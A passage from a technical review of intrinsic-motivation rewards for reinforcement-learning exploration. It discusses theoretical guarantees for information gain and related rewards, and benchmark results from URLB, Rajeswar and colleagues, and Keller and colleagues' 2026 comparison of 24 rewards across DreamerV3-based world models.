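Rewards based on absolute or Hellinger changes in the agent's beliefs depend on the path those beliefs take, so many small updates can earn more than one large one. For example, each time the agent rules out half of the remaining worlds, the absolute changes in its probabilities add up to 1, so three steps earn 3. Jumping straight to certainty earns only 1.88. With information gain or squared change, the expected total reward depends only on where the beliefs start and end.

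Viteri and colleagues also construct a problem for compression progress in which one of two buttons reveals the unknown world. If the compressor's description language and background knowledge are fixed in advance, they can choose the revealing button so that at least one optimal policy presses the other one first. Every later observation repeats the first, so that policy never learns which world it is in. They leave open whether this can happen when the compressor knows the set of possible worlds.

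### When information gain rewards every improvement

Cumulative information gain increases with every strict improvement in exploration under these conditions:

- The numbers of possible worlds, actions and observations are finite.
- The agent initially gives every world a positive probability.
- The agent updates its beliefs exactly.
- The total is undiscounted and covers unlimited time.

The squared-change reward has the same guarantee. The proof uses a, the probability of the least likely world. If a reproduction has an average error of ε, its error in any single world is at most ε/a, so the worst error approaches zero as the average error does. In the alarm environment, later alarms are ever less likely, so there is no smallest probability and this proof does not work. Viteri and colleagues extend the guarantee to infinite sets of worlds that satisfy an additional mathematical condition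 called compactness.

Discounting can break the guarantee. Suppose an agent can either learn one bit now or wait 70 steps and learn both that bit and another. Waiting is strictly better under the comparison. With γ = 0.99, however, the discounted value of waiting is only 2 × 0.99^70 ≈ 0.99 bits, so the agent takes the single bit now.

Viteri and colleagues also define a score directly from the reproduction errors. It rewards every strict improvement in any set of worlds, but no general algorithm can compute it. In a planning study with 22 small sets of worlds, they chose policies to minimise the average error in reproducing three-step histories. In 18 of them, these policies had a lower worst error on four-step histories than policies chosen by squared change. In an earlier benchmark with a different measure of success, there were five ties and five losses against squared change, and no wins.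 It is therefore unclear whether the new score has a practical advantage.

All these theorems concern policies that maximise a reward exactly. An agent in training tries many policies, so its stored experience may include inspections even if its final policy never inspects. The failures show which behaviour the rewards favour when optimisation succeeds, but not how much an agent will have observed by the end of training.

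### Early tests on later tasks

For several years, researchers tested each reward with its own tasks and learning algorithm, which made results hard to compare. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. An agent controls a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm for up to two million steps without extrinsic reward. It then has 100,000 steps with extrinsic reward to learn one of four tasks for that body, such as running or reaching a particular position.

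Laskin and colleagues compared eight pre-training methods, all with the same underlying learning algorithm. The best reached 40% to 70% of the score of an agent trained on the task for two million steps. When agents received joint positions and similar measurements, those without pre-training did about as well as most pre-trained agents. Pre-training was more useful with camera images, although most methods scored 20% to 50% lower with images than with measurements. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pre-training did not help or lowered the later score.

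These agents carried over an encoder, a policy and a critic, the network that estimates future reward. Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, argued that such components are too closely tied to the intrinsic reward. They instead carried over a world model, which predicts the results of actions well enough for the agent to practise inside it. The table gives the average scores on the image version of the benchmark:

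| Agent | Pre-training | World model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | No | 17.7% |
| DreamerV2 | No | Yes | 28.2% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Yes | No | 39.0% |
| Plan2Explore (ensemble disagreement) | Yes | Yes | 76.6% |
| Rajeswar and colleagues' method | Yes | Yes | 93.6% |

Both ensemble agents use the same kind of intrinsic reward, but the one with a world model scored almost twice as high. DreamerV2 also has a world model, yet it reached only 28.2% without pre-training, so the world model alone does not explain the result. Some of the final improvement came from a new planning method and from choosing more selectively what to carry over from pre-training.

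Carrying over the critic consistently made performance worse, because the critic had learned to predict intrinsic rewards. Carrying over the exploratory policy helped the walker and the four-legged robot, whose tasks give frequent rewards. It harmed the robot arm, whose rewards are sparse, perhaps because the policy kept moving the arm away from the target.

Rajeswar and colleagues point out that the benchmark's environment is almost identical during exploration and testing, which makes it easier to reuse a world model. When they added delays, randomness and changes to the robot's body before the testing phase, pre-training still beat 100,000 steps of training from scratch. They tested this only on walking, with two robot bodies.

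### Twenty-four rewards and three representations

The preprint *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) extends this comparison to 24 intrinsic rewards. Nine are "curiosity" rewards, such as prediction error and ensemble disagreement; four are "entropy" rewards, such as distances to past states; and eleven are "competency" rewards, such as empowerment and skill discovery.

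All the agents build on DreamerV3, whose world model has a recurrent network that carries information from step to step. Keller and colleagues train it in three ways:

- DreamerV3 reconstructs the current observation.
- NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's output for the next observation.
- R2-Dreamer matches the world model's current state to the encoder's output for the current observation.

NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer use redundancy reduction to prevent collapse. All three versions also penalise information that the model could not predict from the past, much as the sequential information bottleneck does.

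The intrinsic reward is computed from the recurrent state, but it affects the world model only through the experience the agent collects. This makes the set-up a good test of whether a reward leads to useful experience, at least for this kind of model.

#### Performance before practising the task

In the zero-shot tests, the agent explores for its intrinsic reward while a separate network learns to predict the task's reward. The agent then trains a task policy inside the world model. It never acts in the environment to pursue the task, but it does use records of the task's reward. Keller and colleagues compare the results with those of a "task-supervised" agent, which is trained on the task in the ordinary way.

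On 25 DM Control tasks where the agent observed measurements from its body instead of images, many rewards matched the task-supervised agent after a million steps of exploration. The best included ensemble disagreement and Never Give Up (NGU), which multiplies novelty within the episode by an RND bonus for novelty over the agent's lifetime.

Craftax-Classic was much harder. After five million steps, the best agent reached 51% of the task-supervised score. Progress depends on long sequences of steps that build on one another, and the agents saw only images. Many entropy and competency rewards that beat random actions in DM Control did not beat them here, but simple forward-model error did well. Reconstruction gave the best results for curiosity and entropy rewards, while competency rewards worked better with NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer.

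The best representation also depended on the input. In one test, agents explored with the two-legged walker and then used their world models for standing, walking and running. With body measurements as input, R2-Dreamer transferred well to these tasks. With images, reconstruction worked particularly well for curiosity and entropy rewards, while competency rewards did much worse than either.

In RoboKitchen, a simulated robot arm had six tasks, including moving a kettle, operating a light switch and sliding a cabinet door. Keller and colleagues tested only the reconstruction model there. An agent with the RND reward opened the microwave every time, but no intrinsic reward led to success with the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL ever operated the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts. Some agents ran on different versions of the code, so the researchers do not treat the results as a precise ranking.

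#### Learning the task with practice

Keller and colleagues then let the agents practise in the real environment. They kept the world model and the stored experience but replaced the task policy, critic and reward predictor with untrained ones. Any advantage therefore came from the model and the data, not from a policy that had already learned to move.

In Craftax, NGU with reconstruction scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch. The agent trained from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps, or 6.2 times as many, to reach 15.8. These counts exclude the five million steps of exploration during pre-training, so pre-training used more steps than it saved for a single task. It would save steps overall if a second task benefited equally from the same model.

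More elaborate rewards were not reliably better. The next table gives the average gain over training from scratch, as a percentage of the task-supervised score. Each average covers all three representations on the walker with body measurements, the walker with images, and Craftax.

| Reward | Main addition to the simpler reward | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-model error | – | 17.7% |
| ICM | Inverse-model features | 12.8% |
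| C-TeC | Contrastive features of future states | 0.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement | – | 19.8% |
| MAX | Comparison of full probability distributions | 18.0% |
| CIG | Information gain over a sequence of steps | 10.7% |
| RND | – | 20.1% |
| NGU | Novelty within the episode | 23.8% |
| APT variant | – | −1.7% |
| Proto-RL | Prototypes | 25.8% |

ICM and C-TeC learn features specifically for the reward, but simple forward-model error did better using the features the world model already had. Extra memory helped NGU, and prototypes seem to have helped Proto-RL. The differences between neighbouring scores are small, and the rewards differ in more than the property listed in the table.

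#### Too much practice inside the model

Keller and colleagues also varied how long the task policy trained inside the world model before practising in the environment. With the walker, more training improved both the initial score and the score after practice. In Craftax, increasing the number of updates from 5,000 to 50,000 improved the initial score but reduced the score after practice. With 500,000 updates, the initial score improved no further, and the score after practice fell sharply.

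Keller and colleagues suggest that the model represented familiar situations well but lacked the transitions needed for further progress, so longer training tied the policy to those situations. But the longest condition is not directly comparable with the shorter ones, because it used a policy trained throughout exploration, while they started with a new policy and a finished model.

### What the comparison can and cannot isolate

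Keller and colleagues' strongest overall combination was curiosity with reconstruction. To summarise six tests, they ranked the 24 rewards within each representation from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), then selected the four best rewards from each group and the representation that suited them best. Curiosity with reconstruction averaged 83, entropy with reconstruction 65, and competency with NE-Dreamer 53.

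This procedure favours the larger groups. It drops the weakest five curiosity rewards and the weakest seven competency rewards, but keeps all four entropy rewards, including the APT variant that did worse than training from scratch. Proto-RL had the highest average gain in the table above, although it belongs to the entropy group. Four of the six tests use the same walker, and the researchers chose the best rewards using the same results they summarise. The averages describe these experiments well but are weak evidence that curiosity rewards would do best in a new environment.

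The comparison of representations is hard to interpret because the methods also use different predictors and loss scales. Reconstruction uses a decoder, NE-Dreamer a transformer and R2-Dreamer a single linear layer. The main loss has a weight of 1 in NE-Dreamer and 0.05 in R2-Dreamer. Reconstruction might have done well in Craftax because it retains useful details of the image, but the size of the predictor or the weight of the loss could also explain the difference. Keller and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a comparison of complete strategies, not a test of the loss alone.

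Many of the rewards are also adaptations of the original methods. The APT variant trains its features to make neighbours look more novel, whereas the original uses contrastive learning. Two of the four empowerment rewards leave out the maximisation over actions that defines empowerment. A named method may therefore score low because it fits poorly with DreamerV3.

### How do the proofs and experiments fit together?

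Prediction error is a poor reward in the alarm environment but one of the better ones in Keller and colleagues' experiments. These results are compatible because the errors have different causes. The alarm's display never becomes predictable. In DM Control, the simulated physics is predictable, so a large error usually means that the model still has something to learn. Hou and colleagues' MountainCar results, with and without noise, also show that the reward's usefulness depends on the cause of the error. Keller and colleagues report no comparable noise test.

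The agents also differ in how many chances they get to explore. In the alarm environment, the agent cannot reverse its first choice, and the comparison covers one uninterrupted history. Keller and colleagues' agents start many new episodes, so an agent that misses something in one episode can find it in another. Their world models also learn from experience collected by many successive policies.

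Information gain has the strongest theoretical support, but its approximations had no clear advantage in the experiments. Ensemble disagreement did about as well as RND, and the more elaborate CIG did worse. These results do not count against the theorem, which requires exact beliefs about a known set of worlds. A few neural networks only roughly approximate such beliefs, so the theorem gives little reason to expect these methods to outperform the other rewards.

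Competency rewards do poorly in both kinds of study, possibly for different reasons. In the alarm environment, empowerment is computed exactly but still rewards control over something useless. In Craftax, Keller and colleagues suspect that these rewards do poorly because mutual information is hard to estimate from images. Better estimates would solve that problem but not the one in the alarm environment.

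The standards of success differ too. A policy can be strictly worse under Viteri and colleagues' comparison and still prepare the agent perfectly for a task that never depends on the missing information. An agent can also gather informative experience and still score poorly if its world model learns too little from it. The 51% result in Craftax could come from either missing experience or a poor model. Training the same world model on the task-supervised agent's recorded experience would help distinguish these explanations.
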